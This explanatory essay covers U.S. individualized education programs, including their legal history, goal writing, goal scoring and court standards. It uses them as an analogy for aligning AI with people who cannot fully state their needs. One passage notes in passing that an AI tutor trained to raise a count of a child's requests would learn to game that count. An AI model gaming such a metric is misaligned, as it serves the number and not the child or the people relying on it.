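# Individualized education programs and the alignment of AI with people who cannot fully state their needs

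## What is an individualized education program, and what does it have to do with AI?

An individualized education program (IEP) is the written plan that an American public school must have for each disabled student who needs special education. It covers what the student can do now, what the student should be able to do within a year, and which services the school will provide. The parents, teachers, a school district representative, specialists and, where appropriate, the student write the plan together as the IEP team. This requirement comes from the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), which Congress passed in 1975 under another name and last reauthorized in 2004.

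The Congressional Research Service's *IDEA, Part B* (2026) reports that 16.5 percent of public school students, roughly 8.15 million people aged 3 to 21, received services under this law in the 2024–25 school year. The Advocacy Institute's *Number of IDEA-eligible Students Increases 3 Percent in 2024; Tops 8 Million* gives a slightly higher total of 8,194,424, based on Department of Education data for 2024. That is 12.6 percent more than in 2019, although total public school enrollment dipped in the latest year. Experts cited by the education news site K-12 Dive suggest several causes for the increase, including earlier identification of autism and attention disorders and wider screening for learning disabilities.

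Families and schools have spent half a century working on how to serve someone whose own instructions are missing, unreliable or not legally decisive. Designers of AI systems have faced this problem more recently.

### Why Congress required a plan for each child

In 1971 Pennsylvania had four statutes that schools used to keep out children with intellectual disabilities. One freed the state from educating any child whom a school psychologist certified as "uneducable and untrainable." The child then became the responsibility of the welfare department, which had no duty to teach them. Another let schools indefinitely postpone admitting a child who had not reached a mental age of five. The other two dealt with parents' duty to send their children to school, but schools used them as grounds for exclusion, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania explained in *Pennsylvania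 Ass'n, Ret'd Child. v. Commonwealth of Pa* (1972).

In the case now known as PARC, the Pennsylvania Association for Retarded Children and the parents of thirteen children sued the state. They argued that it shut children out of school without notice or a hearing, and that it wrongly assumed some children could not be educated. Four experts testified at a hearing in August 1971, after which the two sides asked to settle. The court's October order, *Pennsylvania Ass'n, Retard. Child. v. Commonwealth of Pa* (1971), adopted their agreement. It recorded the expert view that all people with intellectual disabilities can benefit from education, that most can become self-sufficient with it, and that the rest can learn some self-care. The state promised each of them a free public program suited to their capacities. It also promised to re-evaluate children outside regular classes every two years,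 or every year if a parent asked.

Pennsylvania did not concede that its statutes were unconstitutional, but its attorney general reinterpreted them so that schools could no longer use them to turn children away. PARC is therefore a settlement, and a weaker precedent than a contested ruling would have been. The evidence in the case has lasted better. Officials had excluded children based on a prediction about what they could learn, and expert testimony in court contradicted that prediction.

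The second case came from Washington, D.C., where the school system estimated that it would leave 12,340 disabled children unserved in 1971–72. Seven children sued. Peter Mills, aged twelve, had been in fourth grade when his principal had him removed as a "behavior problem." Steven Gaston's school removed him in first grade for wandering around the classroom. George Liddell, aged eight, had never attended school because the one he applied to rejected him on the ground that he needed a special class. The officials admitted these facts and their duty to educate the children, but argued that they could not comply unless Congress appropriated millions of dollars more or they took the money from other pupils.

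Judge Joseph Waddy (1972), in *Mills v. Board of Education of District of Columbia*, rejected that defense. He held that if funds were short, the district had to spread them so that no child went entirely without schooling. He also required the district to write to parents before placing a child in special education, moving the child or refusing a place. It had to give its reasons, describe the alternatives, tell the parents where they could get a free independent evaluation and offer them a hearing. At the hearing, parents could bring a lawyer, see the school's records and question its witnesses. If the district excluded a child from a regular class, it had to review the child's status and progress periodically.

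Congress considered both cases and passed an interim funding law in 1974. In November 1975 it passed the *Education for All Handicapped Children Act of 1975*, which later became IDEA. In the act's opening findings, Congress reported that the country had more than eight million disabled children. It found that more than half of them did not receive appropriate services and that one million were excluded from the public schools entirely. Others were failing in regular classrooms with undetected disabilities.

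The Public Interest Law Center, which brought PARC, describes the procedural protections in that settlement as a basis for the 1975 Act. The center has an interest in the claim, but the House and Senate reports also traced the law to PARC and Mills, as Justice William Rehnquist noted in *Board of Education v. Rowley* (1982), the Supreme Court's first opinion on the Act. He read the Act as an effort to bring excluded children into school and to make states consider each child individually. Congress did not say how much those children should achieve.

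The Act attaches conditions to federal special education grants, which every state except New Mexico had accepted by 1982. One condition is an IEP for every eligible child. The 1975 definition already had most of the parts that schools use today: a written statement, developed in a meeting, with the child's present levels of performance, annual goals, services, dates, and a way to check at least once a year whether the child was reaching the objectives. The Act's 1975 purpose included meeting children's "unique needs," and Congress has since added preparing them for further education, employment and independent living. Both versions protect the rights of children and their parents in a single phrase that does not acknowledge that the two could conflict.

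### Who writes the plan, and when

Federal regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR, specify the team's members in *Individualized Education Programs*. Parents have a right to be on the team. It also includes at least one special education teacher, and at least one regular teacher if the child spends, or might spend, time in a regular class. The district sends a representative who knows the curriculum and the district's available resources. Someone, who may be one of the other members, must be able to explain what the evaluation results mean for teaching. Parents and the school can each bring other people who know the child or have special expertise, such as a speech therapist.

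The student attends meetings "whenever appropriate," a phrase dating from 1975. But by the time the student turns 16, the plan must include goals for life after school, and the school must invite the student to any meeting about those goals. If the student does not come, the school must take the student's preferences and interests into account some other way.

Parents have a stronger position. The school must agree on a time and place with them and arrange an interpreter if they need one. It may meet without them only if it has kept a record of its calls, letters and visits to them. Still, the people at the meeting do not all want the same thing. The district's representative helps decide what a child needs and also works for the district, which will pay for it.

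The yearly cycle starts with an evaluation, which either a parent or the school may request. The school generally needs the parent's informed consent and then has 60 days to finish the evaluation, unless the state sets a different limit. The school may not rely on a single test. To qualify, a child must have a disability in one of the law's categories and must need special education because of it. A child with asthma or diabetes who learns well with ordinary teaching does not get an IEP, though other disability laws may apply.

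Once the school finds that a child qualifies, the team has 30 days to meet and write the plan. It describes the child's present levels, sets measurable goals based on them, and lists the services, with a start date and frequency for each. The school must begin those services as soon as possible. During the year it reports to the parents on the child's progress, often on the same schedule as report cards. At least once a year the team meets again to check whether the child is reaching the goals and revise the plan as needed. The school fully re-evaluates the child at least every three years, unless the parents and school agree to skip it.

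Parents who disagree with the school can ask for mediation, file a complaint with the state, or request a hearing before an impartial officer without waiting for the annual meeting. The cycle repeats until the student graduates with a regular diploma, stops needing special education, or becomes too old for it. At least a year before the student reaches legal adulthood, the plan must also include a statement that the student has been told which of the parents' rights will pass to them.

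### What the same problem looks like for an AI system

Users usually direct an AI assistant by telling it what to do and correcting it when the result is wrong, or the system infers their preferences from what they choose, click on or rate highly, which researchers call preference learning. In both cases, the designers treat users' words or choices as good evidence of what they want, and assume that they are entitled to have it.

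Alignment means making an AI system do what the people it serves want, or what is good for them. People disagree about which of the two it should be, but the disagreement matters little in practice when a capable adult makes an everyday request. Someone who asks for a seat on the nine o'clock train probably wants that seat, is the best judge of whether it suits her, and will complain if the booking is wrong. If she could not ask, judge or complain, the designers would have to decide whether the system should follow her wishes or serve her welfare, and whose account of either it should accept.

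A person's instructions can fail as a guide for three different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

The person may know what they want but be unable to communicate it. For example, a girl with cerebral palsy who can neither speak nor point may be sitting in a cold classroom, wanting someone to shut the window. An assistant that acts only on request will do nothing for her. She needs a means of expression, such as a speech device that she can control with her eyes, and until she has one, other people will have to guess what she wants.

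The person may be unable to understand the options or foresee their consequences. For example, a man with dementia clearly refuses his heart medicine every morning, but he cannot keep in mind what it is for or what could happen without it. An AI assistant could easily recognize the refusal, but would find it hard to determine whether to treat it as his decision. A better microphone or a better model of his speech would not help with that, though patiently explaining the medicine to him might on some mornings.

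The law may also not allow the person to decide. A fifteen-year-old with dyslexia wants to give up her separate reading lessons and stay in the regular class with her friends. She understands the choice and argues for it well. But her parents hold the legal rights over her special education until she comes of age, so even an assistant that knew her wishes completely would lack the authority to act on them without going through her parents.

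These limits often occur together, and a four-year-old who does not speak is likely to face all of them. They also vary with the decision. The man who cannot weigh up a decision about his heart medicine may be able to choose between soup and a sandwich. It is a serious mistake to infer one limit from another, for instance to assume that a girl who cannot speak does not understand. Pennsylvania's schools made a related mistake when they treated a low mental age as proof that a child could not benefit from teaching.

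The IEP is relevant to AI because it sets goals for a student without depending on the student's own instructions. Several people who know the student in different settings have to agree on the goals, put them in writing, revisit them within a year and answer to an outsider if someone objects. An AI system that serves a nonspeaking child or a man with dementia may instead take directions from a single relative or whoever set up the account.

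A large caveat about the evidence is that many students with IEPs can state their wishes perfectly well. Specific learning disabilities, the legal category that includes dyslexia, account for over 30 percent of the students whom IDEA covers, according to the Congressional Research Service, and most students with dyslexia can say what they want as readily as their classmates. Students with learning disabilities also have different school lives from students with more extensive disabilities. Nearly 79 percent of them spend at least four-fifths of their time in regular classrooms, compared with 21 percent of students with intellectual disabilities.

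It is hard to pick out the students who cannot express or form a wish, because the federal categories are types of disability, such as autism or hearing impairment, and each includes both people who communicate well and people who do not. Nearly all students with IEPs, however, are minors. The record of the past fifty years therefore contains a lot about how adults set goals, and argue over them, for young people who have no legal power to decide. Only part of it concerns people whose wishes are hard to discover, and a finding about students with dyslexia may not apply to them.

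## How is a need turned into a written goal?

Federal rules link the present levels in an IEP to its goals, and the goals to its services. Under the U.S. Department of Education's *Definition of individualized education program*, the present levels must include how the disability affects the student's progress in the curriculum that other children follow. The annual goals must meet the needs that result from the disability. Some goals are academic, and others are functional, covering everyday skills such as getting dressed or asking for help. The services should help the student reach the goals and be based on peer-reviewed research as far as practicable. The plan must also explain how the school will measure progress.

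The rules do not require a separate list of needs. A team can describe what a child does now and state what the child should do in a year without writing down the reasoning that connects the two. Two teams could therefore lawfully set different goals from the same description.

Judges have insisted that an IEP describe the child's present level. *IEP quality in focus* (Claude, Nagro and Brigham, 2025) cites a 2006 case in which a federal court in West Virginia called the child's present level "the foundation on which the IEP must be built." In a 2010 case from Washington, D.C., the judge noted that nobody can assess a student's progress without a statement of present levels.

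### One goal, written twice

Daniel is an invented example. He is nine, autistic and does not speak. He carries a tablet that says a word aloud when he taps its picture, a form of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). For a week his teacher counts how often he uses it to ask for something without being prompted. He averages two requests a day, nearly always for food. When he wants something else, he pulls an adult by the sleeve or drops to the floor. His mother says that at home he often taps the picture of his grandmother, who moved away in the spring.

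Those are Daniel's present levels, and the adults infer different needs from them. His speech therapist thinks he should learn to ask for more kinds of things. His mother wants him to be able to talk about people he misses, and his teacher mainly wants him to stop dropping to the floor. Suppose they agree that he should work on asking for things, and they write, "Daniel will improve his communication skills." In June, his teacher and his mother could disagree about whether he had met this goal, and they would have no way to settle it.

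A measurable version might read: "By June 1, Daniel will use his tablet without a prompt at snack, in art and at recess to ask an adult or a classmate for an object, an activity or help. He will do so at least eight times a day on four out of five consecutive school days. The special education teacher will record his requests on a tally sheet."

The services follow from this goal. The speech therapist will work with Daniel for half an hour three times a week and show the classroom staff how to respond to the tablet. To measure progress, the teacher will keep the tally for one week each month, and the school will send the results home with report cards.

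Daniel's plan also needs intermediate steps, such as four requests a day by November and six by February. Every IEP once had to include such steps, called short-term objectives or benchmarks. The U.S. Department of Education's *Individualized Education Program (IEP)*, a summary of the rules that followed the 2004 law, lists them only for students who take alternate assessments. Alternate assessments are state tests with different standards for students with the most significant cognitive disabilities. A classmate with dyslexia who takes the ordinary test may have an annual goal without intermediate steps.

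With the measurable goal, a substitute teacher who has never met Daniel could keep the tally, and his mother could see by February whether he was on course. The tally counts it when he asks for a cracker, but not when he taps his grandmother's picture, because that is not a request. It also doesn't count "stop," although a child who cannot speak may need a way to refuse more than a way to ask. If he leads his teacher to the window and she understands at once that he wants it open, that doesn't count either, because he did not use the tablet. Nobody records whether he gets what he asks for.

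An aide can also game the goal by handing out crackers one at a time, which can get eight requests from Daniel before snack is over. A developer who trained an AI tutor to increase the number of requests would reward the same tactic.

The team could also write goals for refusing and for talking about people. But each goal would need its own definition, target and tally, and Daniel's teacher also needs time for other students.

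### What researchers find in real goals

Many goals are less precise than Daniel's measurable one. Cox, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Informing Intervention*, scored 530 social, emotional and behavioral goals written for 153 autistic students at 28 schools in the Upper Midwest. About half the goals described a behavior clearly enough for an outsider to recognize it. Seventy percent gave a specific time for checking it, and 45 percent specified the circumstances in which the student should show it. Only 2 percent clearly identified the educator who would judge the result. Fewer than 5 percent gave both the level the student had to reach and how it would be measured. Most gave one without the other, for instance by requiring success in four out of five trials without defining a trial.

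Cox and colleagues had only the goals, not the full plans. Federal rules allow a team to put a detail in one part of the plan without repeating it in another, so some information missing from the goals may have been elsewhere in the plans. Their figures therefore probably overstate how often a school had no way to track progress.

A measurable goal can also miss the student's main difficulty. McKenna, Solis and Garwood (2023), in *Characteristics of Individualized Education Programs for Students With Learning Disabilities*, found 13 studies of ordinary school practice that included students with learning disabilities. The studies covered 1,530 of these students, but 1,044 came from a single Texas study, and only seven studies reported separate findings for this group.

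Catone and Brady (2005) read 120 plans for 54 high school students in a suburban Rhode Island district, all of whom had trouble reading individual words. Seventy-three percent of the plans had no goal or teaching recommendation for that problem. Seventeen percent of the high school plans had no reading goal at all, and 22 percent mentioned basic reading skills in general terms, without an objective or a particular skill to teach. Goals for basic reading became rarer as the students got older, although they still had the difficulty.

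Hott and colleagues (2020), also in the review, examined plans for 89 students with mathematics disabilities in 15 rural districts. Most plans described how the student was doing in mathematics and included a mathematics goal, but the goal often did not fit the description well. McKenna and colleagues consider the research too limited to support general conclusions about plans for students with learning disabilities, but the studies they reviewed reported many more problems than strengths.

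There is less evidence on students like Daniel. Bernabe (2025), in *Using Digital Teacher Input Forms in Developing Present Levels of Academic Achievement*, summarizes work by Kurth and colleagues (2022) on elementary school students with complex support needs. Kurth and colleagues found that the present levels, goals and supports were consistently low in quality in every type of placement, not only in separate special education classrooms.

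It is less clear how much a plan's quality affects the student. Claude and colleagues found little research on this, and the results were mixed. One study they cite, Ruble and McGrew (2013), found that plan quality accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in students' progress toward their goals. La Salle and colleagues (2013), who used a different scoring sheet, found only a limited link between plan quality and results on Indiana's state test. Both findings could be right, since a student can make good progress on a personal goal that the state test does not cover.

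Burns and colleagues (2023) found, in data from more than 200 special education teachers, that better statements of students' present levels predicted higher achievement, particularly in reading and mathematics. But teachers who describe their students carefully may also teach them carefully, so the correlation doesn't show that better statements caused the higher achievement.

### Scoring each goal from −2 to +2

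A tally shows whether Daniel reached his goal, but it cannot be used to compare his progress with that of a classmate who is learning to read. Goal attainment scaling is meant to make such comparisons possible. Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced it in 1968 for mental health services, and education researchers later adapted it.

The team describes five possible results for each goal in advance and numbers them from −2 to +2, with 0 as the result it expects. Wong, Ruble and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Multidimensional Fidelity of COMPASS Consultation*, describe a version in which −2 is the student's present level. Daniel's communication goal might look like this, next to a less ambitious version:

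| Score | Meaning | Requests a day | Requests a day, easier goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Present level | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | Some progress | 5 | 3 |
| 0 | Expected result | 8 | 4 |
| +1 | Somewhat more than expected | 11 | 5 |
| +2 | Much more than expected | 14 or more | 6 or more |

Kiresuk and Sherman's formula combines a student's goals into a single number:

T = 50 + 10·Σwx / √((1−ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

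Here x is the score on a goal, w is the weight the team gives that goal, and Σ means adding up over all the goals. ρ (rho) is the assumed correlation between a student's scores on different goals, and users normally set it at 0.3.

The square root is the standard deviation that the weighted total would have if each goal's score had a standard deviation of 1. The part under the root is Σw² when the goals' scores are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and (Σw)² when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). Dividing by the root puts students with different numbers of goals on a common scale, where 50 means the student did as well as expected overall and 10 points is one standard deviation.

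Suppose Daniel has three goals, each with a weight of 1. He scores 0 on communication, +1 on playing with a classmate and +1 on putting on his coat, so his weighted scores add up to 2. Σw² is 3 and (Σw)² is 9, so the part under the square root is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8. Its square root is about 2.19, and T = 50 + (10 × 2)/2.19, or about 59. At the start of the year, with all three goals at −2, his score was about 23.

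The value of ρ is a convention, and changing it moves the score a little. Daniel would get about 62 if ρ were 0 and about 57 if it were 1. The choice of expected result can change the score much more. On the easier scale, the same eight requests a day would earn +2 on the communication goal instead of 0, and his total would rise from 59 to 68. A school that judged teachers by these scores would give them a reason to expect little of their students.

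Researchers can guard against this by having outsiders rate the goals. In the two trials that Wong and colleagues analyzed, two graduate students independently rated each goal's difficulty, its measurability and the spacing between its five levels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on measurability and spacing was .96 or better in both trials. Their agreement on difficulty was only .59 in the first trial, and the researchers had to adjust for difficulty in their analysis. It rose to .96 in the second trial, so raters can judge difficulty consistently, but an ordinary IEP team has no outside raters.

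Adding up the scores also assumes that every step is worth the same. A research abstract reproduced on Behaviorist Book Club, a site for behavior analysts, lists this among the criticisms of the method, along with doubts about whether scores are comparable between people. Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect more than how a team wrote its scales. Ruble's *Comparative Study of Idiographic vs Nomothetic Outcome Measures for Students with ASD* found that the scores were associated with parents' and teachers' ratings of autistic students, including ratings on the Vineland, a standard measure of everyday skills.

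### Do better goals lead to more progress?

The best experimental evidence comes from trials of the Collaborative Model for Promoting Competence and Success (COMPASS), which Lisa Ruble and Nancy Dalrymple developed for autistic students. A consultant meets the teacher and a parent for about three hours. They discuss the child's strengths, preferences, fears and frustrations, and agree on one social goal, one communication goal, and one goal for learning or independence. They write a teaching plan for each goal, and the teacher adds the goals to the IEP. Over the rest of the year, the consultant coaches the teacher in four one-hour sessions.

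In the first randomized trial of COMPASS, published in 2010, students in the COMPASS group scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on their goals than the comparison group, according to Wong and colleagues. *A randomized controlled trial of COMPASS web-based and face-to-face teacher coaching* (2013), the second trial, randomly assigned 49 pairs of teachers and children to three groups. Compared with a placebo group, COMPASS had an effect of 1.41 standard deviations when the coaching was in person and 1.12 when it was by video. *Randomized Control Trial of COMPASS for Improving Transition Outcomes of Students* (Ruble, McGrew and colleagues, 2018) tested it with students preparing to leave school and found an effect of 2.1.

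These effects are very large for education research, probably in part because the researchers measured the same skills the teachers were working on. Interventions usually show smaller effects on general tests.

Love, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation of COMPASS for use in Autism-Specific Schools in Australia*, ran a trial without the developers, using the schools' own consultants. The 36 students, aged 5 to 18, were split evenly between a COMPASS group and a comparison group. The groups did not differ significantly halfway through the year, but by the end the COMPASS group was 2.94 standard deviations ahead. In the COMPASS group, 75 percent of students met their goals, compared with 50 percent in the comparison group.

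There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of that effect. Thirteen of the 18 comparison students lacked complete goal scores, mostly because the method needed three goals and their plans had fewer, so the researchers had to use estimation to account for the missing scores. The two groups were also measured somewhat differently. The COMPASS teams wrote their five-level scales as part of the program, while a researcher wrote the comparison group's scales from the students' existing plans. A rater who did not know which group was which judged the COMPASS goals to be of higher quality.

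None of these trials tested whether better goals alone caused the progress. Along with new goals, COMPASS families and teachers got a long consultation, detailed teaching plans and repeated coaching. In Australia, the program called for up to three hours of initial consultation and four 90-minute coaching sessions, while the comparison group had two half-hour meetings. To test goals alone, researchers would have to give every teacher the same coaching and randomly vary how well the goals were written.

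The closest thing to such a test is *Type and Dosage of Performance Feedback Following COMPASS Consultation* (Ogle, Ruble and colleagues, 2023), which varied the number of coaching sessions after the initial meeting. Love and colleagues report that students' outcomes changed significantly when their teachers had two or four sessions, but not when they had one or none. COVID-19 disrupted the study's design, so this is not conclusive, but it suggests that agreeing on good goals in September is not enough unless someone helps the teacher work on them.

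Other analyses still suggest that the written plan matters. *Mechanisms of Change in COMPASS Consultation for Students With Autism* (2013) reports that plan quality and teachers' adherence to their teaching plans affected teaching directly and children's progress indirectly. Wong and colleagues found that progress was related to how well teachers taught, how engaged the students were and how teachers responded to coaching. These are statistical relationships within the trials, and the researchers did not randomly assign better or worse plans. A clear goal plausibly helps by giving a teacher and a coach something definite to work on.

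### What is hard to count

If a goal has to be measurable, teams may come to prefer skills that are easy to measure. Cox and colleagues found that 63 percent of goals about completing tasks and 60 percent of goals about compliance described an observable behavior, compared with 36 percent of goals about regulating emotions. It is much easier for an adult to see whether a child sat down when told to than whether he felt calmer.

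These plans still included needs that are hard to measure. A fifth of the goals were about emotions, and more than half were about using language socially, but teams often wrote such goals vaguely. A school under pressure to make every goal measurable risks replacing "Daniel will manage his frustration" with "Daniel will stay in his seat," which he could do while just as upset as before.

None of the 530 goals dealt with self-injury or AAC, although autistic people and their families have named both as priorities. These absences are harder to interpret. Difficulty of counting is a poor explanation, since a teacher can count blows to the head or taps on a screen. The schools may have dealt with self-injury in separate behavior plans, and the published description of the students does not show how many could not rely on speech. But Cox and colleagues cite earlier research in which 30 percent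 of young autistic children who did not communicate verbally had no AAC goal.

Daniel's team could use the present levels section of his IEP to describe what he does with his grandmother's picture, where federal rules do not require everything to be measurable. But the services in an IEP mainly support the annual goals and access to the school's curriculum and activities. If the IEP mentions only in that section that he misses his grandmother, the speech therapist may have no scheduled time to help him talk about her.

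## How much progress must the goals aim for?

A team can write a clear, measurable goal that the student could meet with almost no progress. Daniel's team could aim for three requests a day instead of eight and still follow every rule about how to write a goal. IDEA entitles each eligible child to a "free appropriate public education," but Congress never specified how much progress makes an education appropriate. The Supreme Court has considered the question twice, first in a case about a girl who was doing well at school and later in one about a boy who was struggling.

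### Amy Rowley's interpreter

Amy Rowley, a deaf girl in Peekskill, New York, had very little hearing but was an excellent lip-reader. To prepare for her, several school administrators took a sign-language course, and the school put a teletype machine in the principal's office to communicate with her parents, who were also deaf. Her first-grade IEP placed her in a regular class with a hearing aid that amplified words her teacher spoke into a wireless device, and gave her an hour a day with a tutor and three hours a week with a speech therapist. Her parents also wanted a sign-language interpreter in all her academic classes. The school refused. An interpreter who spent two weeks in her kindergarten class had reported that she did not need him at that time.

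A hearing examiner and the state education commissioner sided with the school, but a federal trial judge sided with the parents, and an appeals court upheld that decision. The trial judge found that Amy did better than the average child in her class but understood much less of what was happening there than she would have if she could hear. The judge's test was to measure how far her performance fell short of her potential and compare that gap with the gap for children without disabilities.

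In *Board of Education of the Hendrick Hudson Central School District v. Rowley* (1982), six U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse. Justice Rehnquist, writing for five of them, found that the Act did not require schools to maximize a child's potential and guaranteed only a "basic floor of opportunity." He wrote that making disabled children's opportunities equal to other children's would require "impossible measurements and comparisons." He added that states take on obligations under the Act in return for federal money, so Congress must state those obligations clearly.

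Rehnquist told courts to ask whether the school followed the Act's procedures and whether the resulting IEP is "reasonably calculated to enable the child to receive educational benefits." For a child in regular classes, passing marks and promotion to the next grade are important evidence of benefit, though not conclusive. Amy was passing comfortably and getting substantial help, so the school did not have to provide the interpreter.

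Justice Byron White dissented, joined by two colleagues. He objected that a school could meet the majority's test by giving a deaf child "a teacher with a loud voice," since she would get some benefit from that. He read the Act as promising an equal opportunity to learn where this is reasonably possible, and wrote that Amy understood less than half of what was said in class. In *The Supreme Court's Decision in Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District*, the education law scholar Perry Zirkel (2017) gives the trial court's figure as about 59 percent of the words spoken to her. On either figure, she missed much of what was said, and her marks did not show it.

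Justice Harry Blackmun also believed that the Act promised a substantially equal opportunity, but he voted with the majority because he thought Amy's services as a whole provided one. Amy therefore might not have received the interpreter even under a higher standard.

### Endrew's repeated goals

Rehnquist confined his analysis to children in Amy's situation and declined to set one test for all students. Lower courts applied his words to all kinds of students anyway, and disagreed about what they meant. Some required a "meaningful" educational benefit, while others required only "some" benefit. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, took "some" to mean "merely more than *de minimis*," or slightly more than trivial.

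Endrew F., an autistic boy, attended public school in Douglas County, Colorado, through fourth grade. His teachers described him as funny and sweet-natured. He also screamed in class, climbed over furniture and other students, sometimes ran away from school, and was terrified of flies, spills and public restrooms. His parents thought he had stopped making progress, because his IEPs carried over largely the same goals from year to year. When the district proposed a similar plan for fifth grade in April 2010, they moved him to Firefly Autism House, a private school. Firefly wrote a plan for his most troublesome behaviors and gave him harder academic goals. His behavior improved significantly within months, and he began to make academic progress he had not made before.

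His parents asked the district to repay the tuition and had to show that it had not offered him an appropriate education. They lost before a state administrative judge, a federal trial judge and the Tenth Circuit, which called the dispute "without question a close case" under its low standard.

In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District RE–1* (2017), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part rejected that standard. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a student whose program aimed for barely more than trivial progress "can hardly be said to have been offered an education at all." An IEP must instead be reasonably calculated to enable "progress appropriate in light of the child's circumstances." For most children in regular classes, that means advancing from grade to grade. A child who cannot reasonably be expected to do that still needs an "appropriately ambitious" program,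 and every child should have the chance to meet "challenging objectives."

The parents had wanted schools to aim higher, for opportunities "substantially equal" to those of children without disabilities. Roberts rejected this standard because the Court had turned down almost the same one in Rowley, and Congress had not materially changed the definition of a "free appropriate public education" since.

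### Why there is no formula

Roberts declined to say what appropriate progress would look like, since that depends on the child. The Act covers students who need a little help to keep up with their classmates and students who are learning to feed themselves. A fixed amount of progress would be too easy for some and out of reach for others. Judges can use grade levels as a rough measure for children who follow the ordinary curriculum, but they have no similar measure for a boy like Endrew.

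The Court also doubted that judges should set the amount. In Rowley, Rehnquist warned them against imposing their own views of good teaching on schools. Experts had disagreed for years about the best way to educate deaf children, and he did not want a court to settle the matter. He also expected that schools following the Act's procedures, including those that gave parents a say, would usually produce adequate plans.

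Roberts kept this deference but made it depend on educators applying their expertise to the particular child. By the time a dispute reaches court, he wrote, judges may expect the school to give a "cogent and responsive explanation" of why the plan should lead to appropriate progress. A district that repeats last year's reading goal might explain that the child was in the hospital for four months. Showing only that the team met on time would not explain why it chose the goal.

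Expertise also matters less when the dispute is about what happened. *Student Who Uses a Letterboard Wins Rare Due Process Case* (Oettinger, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a Virginia hearing officer told a district that deference is not automatic, especially on whether staff had carried out the plan.

Endrew's case went back to Judge Lewis Babcock of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, who had ruled against him in 2014. In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District RE 1* (2018), Babcock reviewed the same record and ruled for Endrew. He had already found that Endrew's progress was minimal, which used to be enough. From second grade on, the district had raised Endrew's goals slightly, carried them over, or abandoned them when he could not meet them. It had also failed to properly address the behavior that kept him from learning.

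The district argued that it deserved deference because its team had followed every procedure. Babcock accepted that the team had done so and did not fault its work, but still found the plan inadequate. Rehnquist had expected good procedure to produce ambitious goals in most cases, but it had not done so in this one.

At the end of his opinion, Babcock faulted the plan for not offering "substantially equal" opportunities, a standard the Supreme Court had just refused to adopt. This was a mistake, though his earlier reasoning about unambitious goals doesn't depend on it. No higher court reviewed the point because the district settled, nearly eight years after Endrew left public school. It paid $1.32 million for tuition and legal costs, according to Chalkbeat's *Douglas County district pays $1.3 million to settle landmark special education case*.

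### Did the decision raise the bar?

On paper, the Endrew F. decision clearly raised the standard in the places that had used the Tenth Circuit's. A judge there can no longer approve a plan just because it offers slightly more than trivial progress, and Endrew won on the same facts on which he had lost under the old rule. Disability Scoop's *Schools Continue To Win Most Special Ed Disputes* reports that, according to Selene Almazan, legal director of the Council of Parent Attorneys and Advocates, half of the federal appeals circuits have raised their standard and parents can use the decision in IEP meetings.

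However, parents who go to court do not win more often. In the first year after the decision, Zirkel examined 49 appeals. Judges upheld 90 percent of the wins that districts had secured before the Supreme Court ruled, according to Lehigh University's *Schools Still Winning Most Special Ed Disputes, Even After Endrew F* (2018). Catherine Merino Reisman, a lawyer for parents, said in Education Week's *A Year Ago the Supreme Court Raised the Bar for Special Ed* (2018) that lower courts would need time to apply the new standard.

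Zirkel (2026), in *The Impact of Endrew F*, drew a random sample of 82 decisions from March 2019 to March 2025. Districts won 71 of the 90 rulings in these decisions on whether an IEP was good enough. His earlier count and one by Moran (2020), in *The IDEA Demands More*, had almost the same result. The counts cover somewhat overlapping periods.

| Count | Years after the decision | Rulings | For districts | For parents |
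|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zirkel, earlier count | First two | 82 | 82% | 18% |
| Moran | First three | 146 | 79% | 21% |
| Zirkel, latest count | Third to eighth | 90 | 79% | 21% |

Zirkel also reports that in the eight years before Endrew F., districts won by the same ratio of about four to one. Any effect of the decision in court should have been largest in the circuits that used to require only "some" benefit. In his latest sample, districts won 78 percent of the rulings in those circuits, about the same as everywhere else.

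These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the parties choose which disputes to take to court. If the new standard led districts to settle their weakest cases and encouraged parents to bring more doubtful ones, districts could still win four out of five cases even though children were getting better plans. Moran acknowledges that settlements may hide some of the decision's effect.

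Zirkel does not find this persuasive. He argues that the chance of winning is only one reason people settle, and that parents withdraw or abandon many cases. He also sees no evidence that the settlement rate changed after 2017. But even if the rate stayed constant, the kinds of cases that settle could have changed, and so could what districts offer before anyone files a complaint. To find out whether goals became more ambitious, researchers would need to compare goals from before and after the decision.

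The judges' written opinions are better evidence that little changed in court, because settlements cannot explain what those opinions leave out. In Zirkel's sample, 35 percent of decisions mentioned that a plan need only be reasonable, not ideal. Only 18 percent mentioned that it should be appropriately ambitious, and 9 percent mentioned the cogent explanation schools should be able to give. Several appeals courts had already concluded that their old tests satisfied the new standard.

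Moran considers this a legal error. He found that only 19 decisions, about 13 percent, applied the Court's main standard together with its language on ambitious programs and challenging objectives, and he argues that judges must apply all three. Zirkel replies that only the main standard is the Court's holding and the rest is explanation. If he is right, a judge may lawfully ignore the opinion's most demanding language and require only "appropriate" progress. Zirkel calls that standard circular because it defines an appropriate education as one that leads to appropriate progress.

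Judges also tend to treat evidence of progress unevenly. Many assess a plan by what the team could have known when writing it, so a child's later failure to progress usually does not count against the school. But Zirkel points out that they often let a school use the child's later success to show that the plan was good.

### The dispute about potential

Amy's trial judge wanted to measure her potential, but the Supreme Court thought such measurements were impossible. Thirty-five years later, Roberts wrote that a team must consider a child's "potential for growth" before writing an IEP. Federal judges still quote the phrase, as in *Coleman v. District of Columbia*, but neither opinion explains how to estimate a child's potential.

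Test scores may not capture a child's potential, and even a reliable estimate of it would not determine what a school owes the child. Amy had an IQ of 122, but her trial judge did not think this captured her full potential, and suspected that she spent much of her energy making up for what she could not hear. The Third Circuit has long judged educational benefit against a child's potential, but Zirkel notes that it is unclear whether this entitles children with high potential or those with low potential to more services.

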